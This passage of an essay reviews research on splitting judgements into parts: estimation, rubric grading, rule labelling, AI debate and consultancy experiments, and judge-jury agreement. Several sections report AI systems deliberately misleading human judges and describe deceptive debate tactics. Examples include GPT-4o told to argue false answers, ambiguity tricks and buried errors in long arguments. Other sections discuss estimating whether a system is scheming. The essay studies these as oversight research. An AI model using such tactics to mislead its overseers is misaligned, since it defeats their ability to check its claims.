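MacGregor and Armstrong's explanation is that people have little feeling for very large numbers and guess something that sounds more reasonable. Splitting helps if it lets them avoid such numbers. For Argentine immigrants, splitting instead made people estimate a very large number, the population of the United States, which they typically misjudged by a factor of about two. Splitting therefore probably helps when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, whatever the size of the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest testing this in advance by checking whether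 people's answers vary less when the question is split.

Errors in the parts can also compound. If two components are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one is 20 percent too high and the other 20 percent too low, the product is only 4 percent too low. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

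Splitting the questions barely improved calibration. People who gave single estimates expected about 39 percent of them to be within 10 percent of the true value, but only 11 percent were. People who split the questions expected 33 percent of their estimates to be that close, and 9 percent were.

The researchers in this experiment chose the components, so they did some of the participants' thinking for them, much as a writer does for readers by stating the mammography problem in counts. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) let groups choose their own components. A group estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, might compare it to a building with 100 storeys of about 3.5 metres each and answer 350 metres, which is only 26 metres too high.

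In their first study, 125 groups of four discussed such questions in online chatrooms. Groups that broke the problems down more tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. The second study was an experiment with 240 people. Groups told to break problems down were more accurate than groups told to combine their first guesses. The groups told to combine guesses may have done worse partly because that method gives people little reason to discuss the problem. In a third study, with 160 people, breaking problems down helped more when a group did it together than when individuals did it alone.

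Related methods for individuals have shown smaller benefits. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people to estimate things such as how long a red fox lives, then to estimate them again. Some first thought of two similar animals they knew more about. The average of a person's two estimates was better than the first one only 52 to 54 percent of the time. On this measure, thinking of similar animals was not reliably better than answering again, although it did better on some other measures.

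### Forecasts that multiply probabilities

Forecasters often split an event into steps that must all happen, then multiply the probabilities. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance, the event has a 33 percent chance. Raising each step to 90 percent raises the event's chance to 59 percent. The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If success at one step makes success at the next more likely and the forecaster forgets this, the final figure will be too low.

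*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, reports finding hardly any tests of this method. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which reports that few studies had compared split forecasts with whole ones. In one that did, people forecast a series of figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately, but that task is very different from multiplying the probabilities of five events. The review also notes that splitting can make forecasts worse, because the parts are less familiar than the whole or because people tire of answering so many questions.

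### Judging one rule at a time

The AI company DeepMind used decomposition to collect human feedback for Sparrow, a chatbot. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) shows the screens that raters saw. In one task, raters saw a single rule, such as not making assumptions about the user, with instructions to have a reasonable conversation while trying to get Sparrow to break it. They then reported whether they had succeeded.

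In another task, raters answered smaller questions before choosing the reply they preferred, such as whether a reply was plausible and whether the evidence shown with it supported its claims. Answers like these would have helped explain the annotator's choice in the comparison about the South African president.

When raters judge one rule at a time, developers can see what was wrong with a reply, which a simple preference doesn't show. DeepMind also asked which reply was better overall, which could pick up qualities that no rule mentioned. But when raters try to make a system break a rule, the results show only that it can, not how often it would in normal use.

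### Rubrics for people

Researchers have since written longer lists of criteria, called rubrics or checklists, often with different criteria for each task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports how well experts agree without them. Three experts made each of 5,651 comparisons between AI-written research reports, and any two of them chose the same report 71.4 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.43 on a scale like that of alpha. It was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35), but even 0.50 leaves plenty of room for rubrics to improve agreement.

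Rubrics can make people very accurate, but only if the criteria are good. In an experiment in *RubricBench* (2026), people used rubrics to decide which of two AI answers was better. They were right 92 percent of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61 percent with rubrics written by a model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One model-written rubric rewarded an answer for following the user's instructions literally, which led to the approval of content that broke a safety policy. Applying it more carefully would not have helped, because it had replaced "Is this a good answer?" with "Does this do what the user asked?"

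The experiment compared the two kinds of rubric but had no group that judged the same answers without one. Since a bad rubric may well be worse than none, the experiment doesn't show whether splitting the question improved accuracy.

### Rubrics for models

Developers also give rubrics to language models that grade other models' answers. In the *RubricBench* experiment, a Gemini model was right 83 percent of the time with rubrics written by people and 54 percent of the time with rubrics written by models, which is close to guessing. Bad criteria reduced its accuracy about as much as they reduced people's.

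The wording of each criterion can also affect how a model grades. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that editing rubrics that score essays on separate criteria mostly brought GPT-4o's scores closer to those of human experts. It recommends adding examples and context. But models that checked whether answers had followed instructions strongly tended to answer "yes" when given several yes-or-no questions at once, so adding up their answers would give nearly everything a high score.

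*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to improve rubrics without human labels. An editing model divided the rubrics for three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and clarified them, and five models then used them to grade answers. The new rubrics made the models agree more with one another, but not more with people.

Part of the procedure shows why this can happen. A simple program took over certain criteria, such as whether an answer stopped mid-sentence, but only if its results matched the majority of the models at least 90 percent of the time. This standard is good at removing disagreement among the models, but if most of them misunderstand a criterion in the same way, the program has to repeat their mistake to pass.

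### When the parts give a different verdict

The combined verdict can differ from the one people would give directly, even if the criteria include everything the rule mentions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's dog policy and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. For example, the meal policy prohibited high sugar content, and the dog policy prohibited large dogs.

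For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people saw each one and said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing that there was a rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves:

if feature 1 or feature 2 or feature 3 is present, the rule is broken

Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the photograph or comment broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. The questions about features produced more violations under all four rules, although logically the two methods should give the same results. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

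The two methods gave significantly different results for 38 percent of the meal photographs, and for 63 percent of those that people found hard to agree on. For comments, the results differed significantly in only 3.5 percent of cases overall.

### How small errors add up

The "any" rule itself can turn small errors into large ones. Suppose that a dog has none of the three prohibited features, but that each person has a chance p of wrongly saying yes to each one. If these mistakes are independent,

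chance of a wrong "violation" = 1 − (1 − p)³

| Wrong "yes" on each feature | Wrong "violation" |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 66% |

In the last row, 70 percent of people correctly say no to each feature, yet 66 percent of the combined verdicts are wrong. A developer who applied the rule to each person's answers and then took a majority vote would conclude that the dog broke the rule, but taking a majority vote on each feature before applying the rule would give the correct verdict that it didn't.

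A rule that required all three features would instead tend to miss real violations. The errors add up less if the same people make all of them. If the 10 percent who are wrong about one feature are also wrong about the other two, the "any" rule gives the wrong verdict only 10 percent of the time.

This arithmetic explains how a small difference could grow, but not why there was a difference. For 11 of the 12 features, people were less likely to say that the feature was present if they knew about the rule. As an invented example, suppose that 20 percent of people see each feature when asked only about features, but 14 percent do when asked about a violation. The share of violations would then be 49 percent with the first question and 36 percent with the second.

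Careless participants could account for some of the gap. Someone who answers at random will break the "any" rule 87.5 percent of the time but will report a violation only 50 percent of the time when asked directly. But if everyone else answered both versions alike, about 40 percent of participants would have had to answer at random to produce a 15-point gap.

### Context and the benefit of the doubt

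Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether people who knew the rule judged differently because they had more context. "High skin exposure", for example, might mean one thing in an office and another on a night out. They asked another group about the same features but told them what the judgements were for, such as deciding whether someone could wear the clothes in an office or school. The gap with direct judgements remained. The extra context made no significant difference for meals and dogs, but for comments it increased the share of cases with significantly different results from about 4 to 10 percent.

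The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because mistakenly reporting one could harm the dog's owner, whereas mistakenly calling a dog large is just a factual error. This seems plausible, although they didn't test it directly. If so, "Is this dog large?" is only a substitute for "Does this dog break the rule?", even though the rule mentions only the dog's features.

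They treat the direct judgement as the correct one for training an AI system meant to apply rules as people do, but acknowledge that this is debatable. A company might prefer to apply a rule strictly rather than with human leniency. Their participants were online workers judging invented rules with no real consequences, so judges with real responsibility may behave differently.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained AI models on the two sets of labels, one based on features and the other on direct judgements, and tested them on direct judgements. The models trained on features were less accurate and flagged more violations that people hadn't seen. The loss was comparable to corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For comments, switching a small model to direct judgements improved its accuracy by about 5.5 percent, while using a larger model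 and keeping the labels based on features improved accuracy by 2.1 percent.

Despite these results, judges could still consider features separately. Among people who knew the rule, it made no significant difference whether they gave their verdict before or after saying which features were present. Developers could therefore collect both and let the judge, rather than a formula, decide whether the rule has been broken. This would preserve the reasons for each verdict without changing the question.

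### Combining answers that share their errors

Splitting a verdict into smaller questions is harder when the answers are uncertain and the verdict is a probability. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, for example, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine AI systems doing much of the research on whether the next system is safe to release. Developers would then have to combine many studies into one estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal.

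Some parts of this question would still be hard to judge. For example, experts could easily disagree about how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much larger one. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether this is true of safety research is an open question.

Even if people judge every part correctly, they may combine the answers wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming. As an invented example, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50 percent and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

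Now suppose that all ten papers depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that there is still a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong after everyone has read them. If it is wrong, the papers show nothing, and the chance of scheming is still 50 percent:

P(scheming) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

The risk is about 5 percent, roughly 50 times the first estimate. An estimate can be this far off even when no individual paper contains a mistake, if the person combining the papers treats them as independent.

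The papers could also share errors because the same AI model wrote them or because the human reviewers have the same biases. Such connections can be hard to find, since a group of papers may depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. A developer could simplify the combination by relying on a few important papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for supervising AI systems don't solve this problem. Debate, for instance, normally breaks a claim into a logical argument whose conclusion follows if every step is correct, but it has no satisfactory rule for combining probabilities that depend on one another. Their argument is theoretical, and they propose testing new methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't.

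A simple rubric can have the same problem. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* points out that someone with a poor first impression of an essay may give it low marks on every criterion. Adding up the marks on five criteria would then count that impression five times. Developers could reduce this by giving each criterion to a different person, much as Hammond and Adelman had one group choose the values and another rate the bullets. But if an essay's confident tone impresses all five people, their marks will still share the same error.

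## Experiments with people judging AI arguments

Most people can tell whether a dog is large, but few can tell whether a drug works or a contract is valid. Splitting such a question into smaller ones may not help, because people may still be unable to answer those. Another approach is debate, which Irving wanted to make robust to systematic human errors.

### From "Is this true?" to "Which case holds up?"

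*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, after which a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train both systems to win. A judge who could not work out the answer alone might still notice that one side keeps dodging an objection.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal game that shows how this could work. Two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and one of them lies about it. They can draw rectangles to show the judge where things are, and at the end each can reveal a single pixel. In one example, the honest player points out a dog's floppy ear, and the liar calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest player replies that part of the cat's head would then be where there are only bricks. An honest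 player can press the liar about smaller and smaller areas until the liar makes a claim that one pixel disproves. Honest players won most of these games, but that may be because people find it hard to lie quickly and consistently, and an AI system might not.

In a debate, judges decide which case holds up instead of directly deciding what is true. The two questions have the same answer only if the truth is easier to defend, which depends partly on the judge. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify judges' existing tendencies. Judges who change their minds when someone exposes a bias should become more accurate, while judges who welcome any argument for what they already believe should become less accurate.

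Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In most experiments, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge, although in ordinary use nobody has told the model which side to take.

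### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on contested claims. The researchers chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients.

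The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 judges. Half held mainstream views. The other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false and how confident they were. They then read three rounds of argument, in which they could question the AI systems, and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite reliable and unreliable sources, but the judges couldn't look at them. When GPT-4o played the consultant, the researchers instructed it that winning mattered more than complete honesty.

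There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average. Judges gave the right answer at these rates:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2), although a caption in the paper describes it as significant. Because sceptical judges started out slightly more accurate in the debate sessions, they improved only 2 points more with debate than with consultancy.

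Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptical judges. But when a consultant was wrong, mainstream judges reached the right answer in only about 29 percent of sessions, compared with 47 percent for sceptical judges. Mainstream judges may have trusted a confident expert more, but this is unconfirmed, since a test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was inconclusive.

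Debate seems to have helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debate sessions and 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions. Judges who started out wrong were about equally likely to correct themselves in debate and consultancy. Among those who were wrong and very confident, 33 percent changed their minds after a debate and 42 percent after a consultancy, but this difference may be due to chance.

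The study has two weaknesses. The consultancy sessions came first, so the judges had more practice by the time of the debates. The researchers also picked only 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, which is reassuring, but careful people may also get more out of three rounds of argument.

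The other weakness is that the claims may not have been very divisive. Mainstream and sceptical judges differed by only 2 to 4 points in their first answers, whereas liberals and conservatives in Kahan's survey were about 60 points apart on the causes of global warming. Some of the claims were about the antibody levels of men and women or how bats' immune systems evolved, and few people's loyalties depend on those. The experiment shows that debate can help people with opposing views of the pandemic, but it is weaker evidence that debate helps on questions where partisan reasoning is strong.

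### Confidence after a debate

Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average of

(confidence − result)²

where confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who says "50 percent" every time scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

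The judges' average score (lower is better) improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Before hearing any arguments, they would have scored better by saying they had no idea. They did slightly better than that baseline after a debate and much worse after a consultancy. They remained overconfident in both cases, especially when they were more than 80 percent sure.

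Some judges may not have treated the confidence scale as a probability. On a true-or-false question, anyone less than 50 percent sure of an answer should choose the other one, but some judges gave confidence ratings below 40. Their scores partly reflect this misunderstanding, although it should have affected both kinds of session.

### How often is the adviser right?

Consultancy looks bad in this experiment partly because the researchers made the consultant wrong about half the time. Rahman and colleagues give enough detail to estimate what would happen with a better one. In the 218 sessions where the consultant was right, judges' accuracy rose from about 62 to 84 percent. In the other 230, it fell from about 61 to 37 percent. If the consultant is right in a share q of cases, then

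accuracy after consultancy ≈ 0.84 × q + 0.37 × (1 − q)

This gives about 60 percent at q = 0.5, 70 percent at q = 0.7 (the same as debate), and 79 percent at q = 0.9. People might also trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right, which would change both numbers.

A real AI system normally gives the answer it considers most likely. Researchers call this open consultancy, and it is a much harder baseline for debate to beat. Rahman and colleagues did not test people who heard GPT-4o argue only for its preferred answer, so their result doesn't show that debate is better than asking a good model.

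Experiments with an assigned consultant are still useful. Developers worry most about capable systems arguing for something false, and such cases may be too rare to study unless researchers create them. The 50–50 design is a fair test of how people cope with a misleading adviser, but it gives a poor estimate of how accurate they would be overall. It would make sense to report results separately for consultants arguing for right and wrong answers.

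### When people know that the AI is usually right

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who were advised by a model that was right three quarters of the time. It first reanalysed a well-known experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either unaided people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that careful questioning, such as asking the model for specific facts, had helped.

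But on the factual test in that experiment, people did best when they didn't talk to the model. They exchanged an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model.

As an invented example, suppose someone knows the answers to 30 out of 100 questions with four options each. By guessing the rest, they would get about 48 right. The model gets 65 right, and its mistakes are spread evenly. If the person answers the 30 questions they know and copies the model on the other 70, they will get

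30 + 0.65 × 70 ≈ 76

without noticing a single mistake in the model's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. Longer conversations may just be a sign of harder questions, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. On a second test, about long stories that nobody had time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference.

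The team then ran two experiments on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. An extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives the details of the first, in which 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read an argument for each answer before the chat. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who had only the chat were right 69 percent of the time, significantly less than the model, and people who also read the arguments were right 73 percent of the time. The difference between the two groups was too small to show that the arguments helped overall.

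People who saw both arguments moved less towards the model's answer overall, and were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result resembles what Rahman and colleagues found with consultants who were wrong.

People who saw both arguments were less well calibrated, with a worse Brier score (0.376) than people who didn't (0.329), whereas debate improved the score in the COVID-19 experiment. The two results are compatible because whether an argument for the other side improves calibration depends on how often the other side is right. Trusting a single adviser does much less harm if the adviser is right three times out of four than if the adviser is right half the time.

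Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. These are real successes, but a model that stayed consistent would be much harder to catch.

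### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

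The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who didn't. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In effect, the suggestions split the question "Is this answer correct?" into parts, and most of the parts missed the mistake.

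People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after checking it, even when the answer was wrong. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the answer and concluded that the AI must be correct.

That reasoning has some merit. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and 20 minutes of research exposes 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Of the 95 answers that survive, 75 are right, so confidence in a surviving answer should rise from 75 to 79 percent. But confidence in the 5 exposed answers should drop to almost zero, so average confidence across all 25 wrong answers should fall to about 63 percent. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose, which is hard to explain unless people interpreted what they found in the model's favour, as Recchia and colleagues believe, or started out trusting the model less than its accuracy warranted.

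These experiments tested simple kinds of help with older models, and none tested a full debate over several rounds. Recchia and colleagues do not claim that debate fails in general, but in 2026 they knew of no published experiment in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

### Does it matter what the debate is about?

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that two people can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only they have seen, because the judge has nothing to check. Whether the judge can check anything may also explain some of the differences between experiments.

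Debates about reading passages have given some of the best results. Rahman and colleagues report that non-expert judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy in Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In 2023, Michael and colleagues reported that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many errors in the consultancies occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to present that evidence, and quoting a sentence from the story can settle many disputes about what happened in it.

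Claims about COVID-19 are harder to settle this way. A debater can quote a study, but the judge can't tell from the quotation whether the study was any good or whether ten others contradict it. In law and surgery, a layperson may also find a fact without understanding why it matters.

Judging Lojban translations may be easier than it looks. One question in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues asked for the better translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed by a single word, *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. Someone who looks up both words and finds that the second means "scream" can choose correctly without knowing anything else about the language. With a good argument, a judge can settle the original question by answering an easier one, such as what these two words mean.

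The 88 percent for stories and the 70 percent for COVID-19 can't be compared fairly, because the judges, models and difficulty all differed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing people's answers before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy, a pattern similar to that in the COVID-19 experiment. But the people in the debates started 10 points lower, so they may have improved partly because their first guesses were unlucky. Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but with a p-value of 1.0 this is no evidence that the benefit carries over.

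AI judges are cheaper than people, but it is unclear how well they can replace them. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8 percent of the time, almost the same as people. Its accuracy was 78.5 percent when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human judges and let the debaters see them. Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims with AI judges only, so nobody knows whether people with strong views on the climate would have benefited. About 80 percent of those claims were true, so a judge could score well by calling every claim true. An AI judge may also have learned the answers in training. According to the title of the 2026 study, weaker models, unlike people, didn't correct themselves.

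### Wrong answers that convince people

Debate is meant to protect people from AI systems that have learned to sound right. Critics found bugs in the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, so it is still uncertain how often training on human approval produces such systems.

The later experiments show that a model can mislead people without any such training. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o had only an instruction to argue for a false answer. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they still had it afterwards in only 49 percent of sessions, or 40 percent among mainstream judges.

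Better models may make this worse. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so the judges were less accurate when the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its 49 percent may understate how well a current system could argue for something false. But a current system would presumably also be better at exposing falsehoods when it is the opposing debater. The GPT-4o experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

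*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four kinds of oversight game. Debate succeeded more often than the other three at the same gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. The 2026 paper itself examines whether debate gives a weaker judge better training labels than a consultant that doesn't have to defend falsehoods. As its title indicates, it found a benefit. This comparison is fairer than the one with a 50–50 consultant, but the purpose was to improve training labels rather than to help people reach a verdict.

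When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges, debate was not consistently better overall than open consultancy. With debate, the judges did better when the stronger model was wrong and worse when it was right. Debate may therefore work partly by making judges doubt the model in general, which is useful only if the model is wrong often enough or its mistakes are serious enough. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues found a benefit when the model was wrong without a matching loss when it was right.

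### When the debate goes wrong because of the question

A judge can also choose the wrong side because the question is unclear. In Irving and Askell's informal trial where the lay judge believed a liar, two experts debated whether PP and BPP, two classes of computing problem, are probably equal. The honest expert could easily have corrected the judge's misunderstanding, but didn't know about it. In the next trial, a judge could ask questions throughout, and other people then judged the finished transcript. This simple form of clarification requires only that the debaters find out how the judge has understood the question.

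A debater who exploits unclear language on purpose is harder to deal with. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates on physics puzzles, with people as the debaters. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes. In free discussion, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably find it. The dishonest debater could avoid a question by claiming not to understand it, or get the judge to accept a misleading breakdown of the problem and then fill it in with true statements.

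The team therefore had debaters split their answers into smaller claims and argue about one of them at a time. This exposed the problem of ambiguity. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to show that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater makes two smaller claims:

- there are three primes between 0 and 5
- there are two primes between 5 and 10

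If the opponent challenges the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent challenges the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each claim is true on one reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice. A judge who sees only one of the claims will find nothing wrong with it.

An attentive opponent can explain the trick with primes in a sentence, but the tricks in the physics puzzles were much harder to explain. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, "the iceberg" could mean only the ice or the ice and the air together, and the dishonest debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack. The honest debater had only a few hundred characters to explain this to someone who didn't know the physics.

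The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a separate copy of the opponent, which can't see what the opponent says elsewhere in the debate, and then quote the answer to the judge. With human debaters, a teammate can play the copy. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second claim is false, because only 7 remains. If it says that both ranges include 5, the honest debater can attack the addition instead. The dishonest debater therefore has to choose one meaning before knowing which will help.

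This is a clarifying rewording made during the argument, so no one has to foresee every ambiguity when writing the question. It helped in several of the team's examples, though they published no controlled comparison of judges' accuracy with and without it. Cross-examination also works only if the question has one intended meaning. If a debate about whether an answer is "harmful" depends on what counts as harm, making each side state its definition will show the judge where they differ, but not which definition to use.

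Later debates revealed a problem that cross-examination doesn't solve. A dishonest expert could often build a long argument containing a mistake that the honest expert couldn't find, even when both knew that the conclusion was false. If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks five steps at random has a 95 percent chance of missing it. A sound argument of the same length would look almost identical, and a dishonest opponent could cast doubt on it by claiming that it must also contain an error. The judge may therefore answer only clear questions, get them all right, and still reach the wrong verdict on the whole argument.

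## Records of juries, fact-checking crowds and AI preference data

A juror does much the same job as the judge in a debate between AI systems. People without legal training hear two sides argue for opposite verdicts and decide which has the better case. Researchers have studied the results of thousands of real trials, and social media companies and AI developers now hold much larger records of lay judgements about posts and chatbot answers. Unlike most experiments, these records come from people doing the actual job. But nobody assigned the cases at random, so it is harder to tell why people judged some kinds of case better than others.

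### How often judges and juries agree

Nobody can usually check whether a jury was right, so researchers ask the trial judge how they would have decided the same case. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel did this for 3,576 American criminal trials in the 1950s. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, did it again for 318 trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. With juries that couldn't reach a verdict split evenly between conviction and acquittal, the results were:

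| | 1950s | 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

These figures make agreement look better than it is, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. Two people who each convicted about three quarters of defendants at random would agree about 62 percent of the time. Alpha, worked out from the percentages in the table, is only about 0.41 for the 1950s and 0.34 for 2000–01. These values are close to those for gun control and commercial issues in the labelling experiment by Nakamura and colleagues.

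The rate of disagreement does put a limit on accuracy. If every case has one correct verdict, then either the judge or the jury is wrong whenever they differ, so

judge's error rate + jury's error rate ≥ 25%

At least one of them must therefore have an error rate of 12.5 percent or more. The rate could be much higher, because both may also be wrong in cases where they agree.

The judge's verdict was also hypothetical, while the jury's decided the case. Some judges might have been more cautious if the decision had been theirs.

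Zander (2026), in *What the Crown Court Study tells as to Whether Trial by Jury*, looks back at a 1992 survey of more than 800 jury trials in England and Wales. Judges said whether the verdict was surprising in the light of the evidence, rather than whether they would have decided the same way. They were surprised by 14 percent of verdicts, but by 25 percent of acquittals and only 4 percent of convictions. Zander regards the results as strong support for trial by jury. However, this is an easier test for a jury to pass than agreement with the judge, because a judge who would have convicted may still not be surprised by an acquittal.

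The answers also depended on who was asked. Defence barristers thought 84 percent of acquittals were understandable given the evidence, compared with 71 percent for judges and 68 percent for prosecution barristers.

### Which cases divide judges and juries

Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges and jurors to rate the evidence for conviction from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest). Judge and jury agreed at these rates:

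| Evidence for conviction | As the judge rated it | As the jurors rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1–2) | 81% | 62% |
| Medium (3–5) | 70% | 68% |
| Strong (6–7) | 86% | 95% |

Judges and juries disagreed most when the judges rated the evidence as middling, as one would expect if close cases are hard. The pattern differs for weak cases when the jurors' ratings are used, but fewer than 30 cases counted as weak by either set of ratings. Jurors also filled in their questionnaires after the verdict, and those who had just acquitted someone had a reason to remember the evidence as weak.

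Complicated evidence made little difference to how often judge and jury agreed. They agreed in 76 percent of the cases that the judge considered simple and 81 percent of those of medium complexity. Agreement fell to 54 percent in the most complex cases, but there were only 13 of them. Complicated law made little difference either. This doesn't prove that jurors understood everything, since judges may find complex cases hard too, and a confused jury can still reach the same verdict as the judge.

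The type of crime explained little of the disagreement. The two exceptions were drug sales in the Bronx, with 54 percent agreement across only 13 cases, and weapons charges in Washington, with 33 percent agreement across only 12 cases.

Agreement varied much more between cities, from 88 or 89 percent in Los Angeles and Phoenix to about 65 percent in the Bronx and Washington. These differences may have little to do with the quality of the juries. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that if Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, prosecutors and defendants will consider it when deciding which cases to settle. Different kinds of case will then reach trial in different cities, and a city where the easy cases settle will have more disagreement even if its jurors are just as good.

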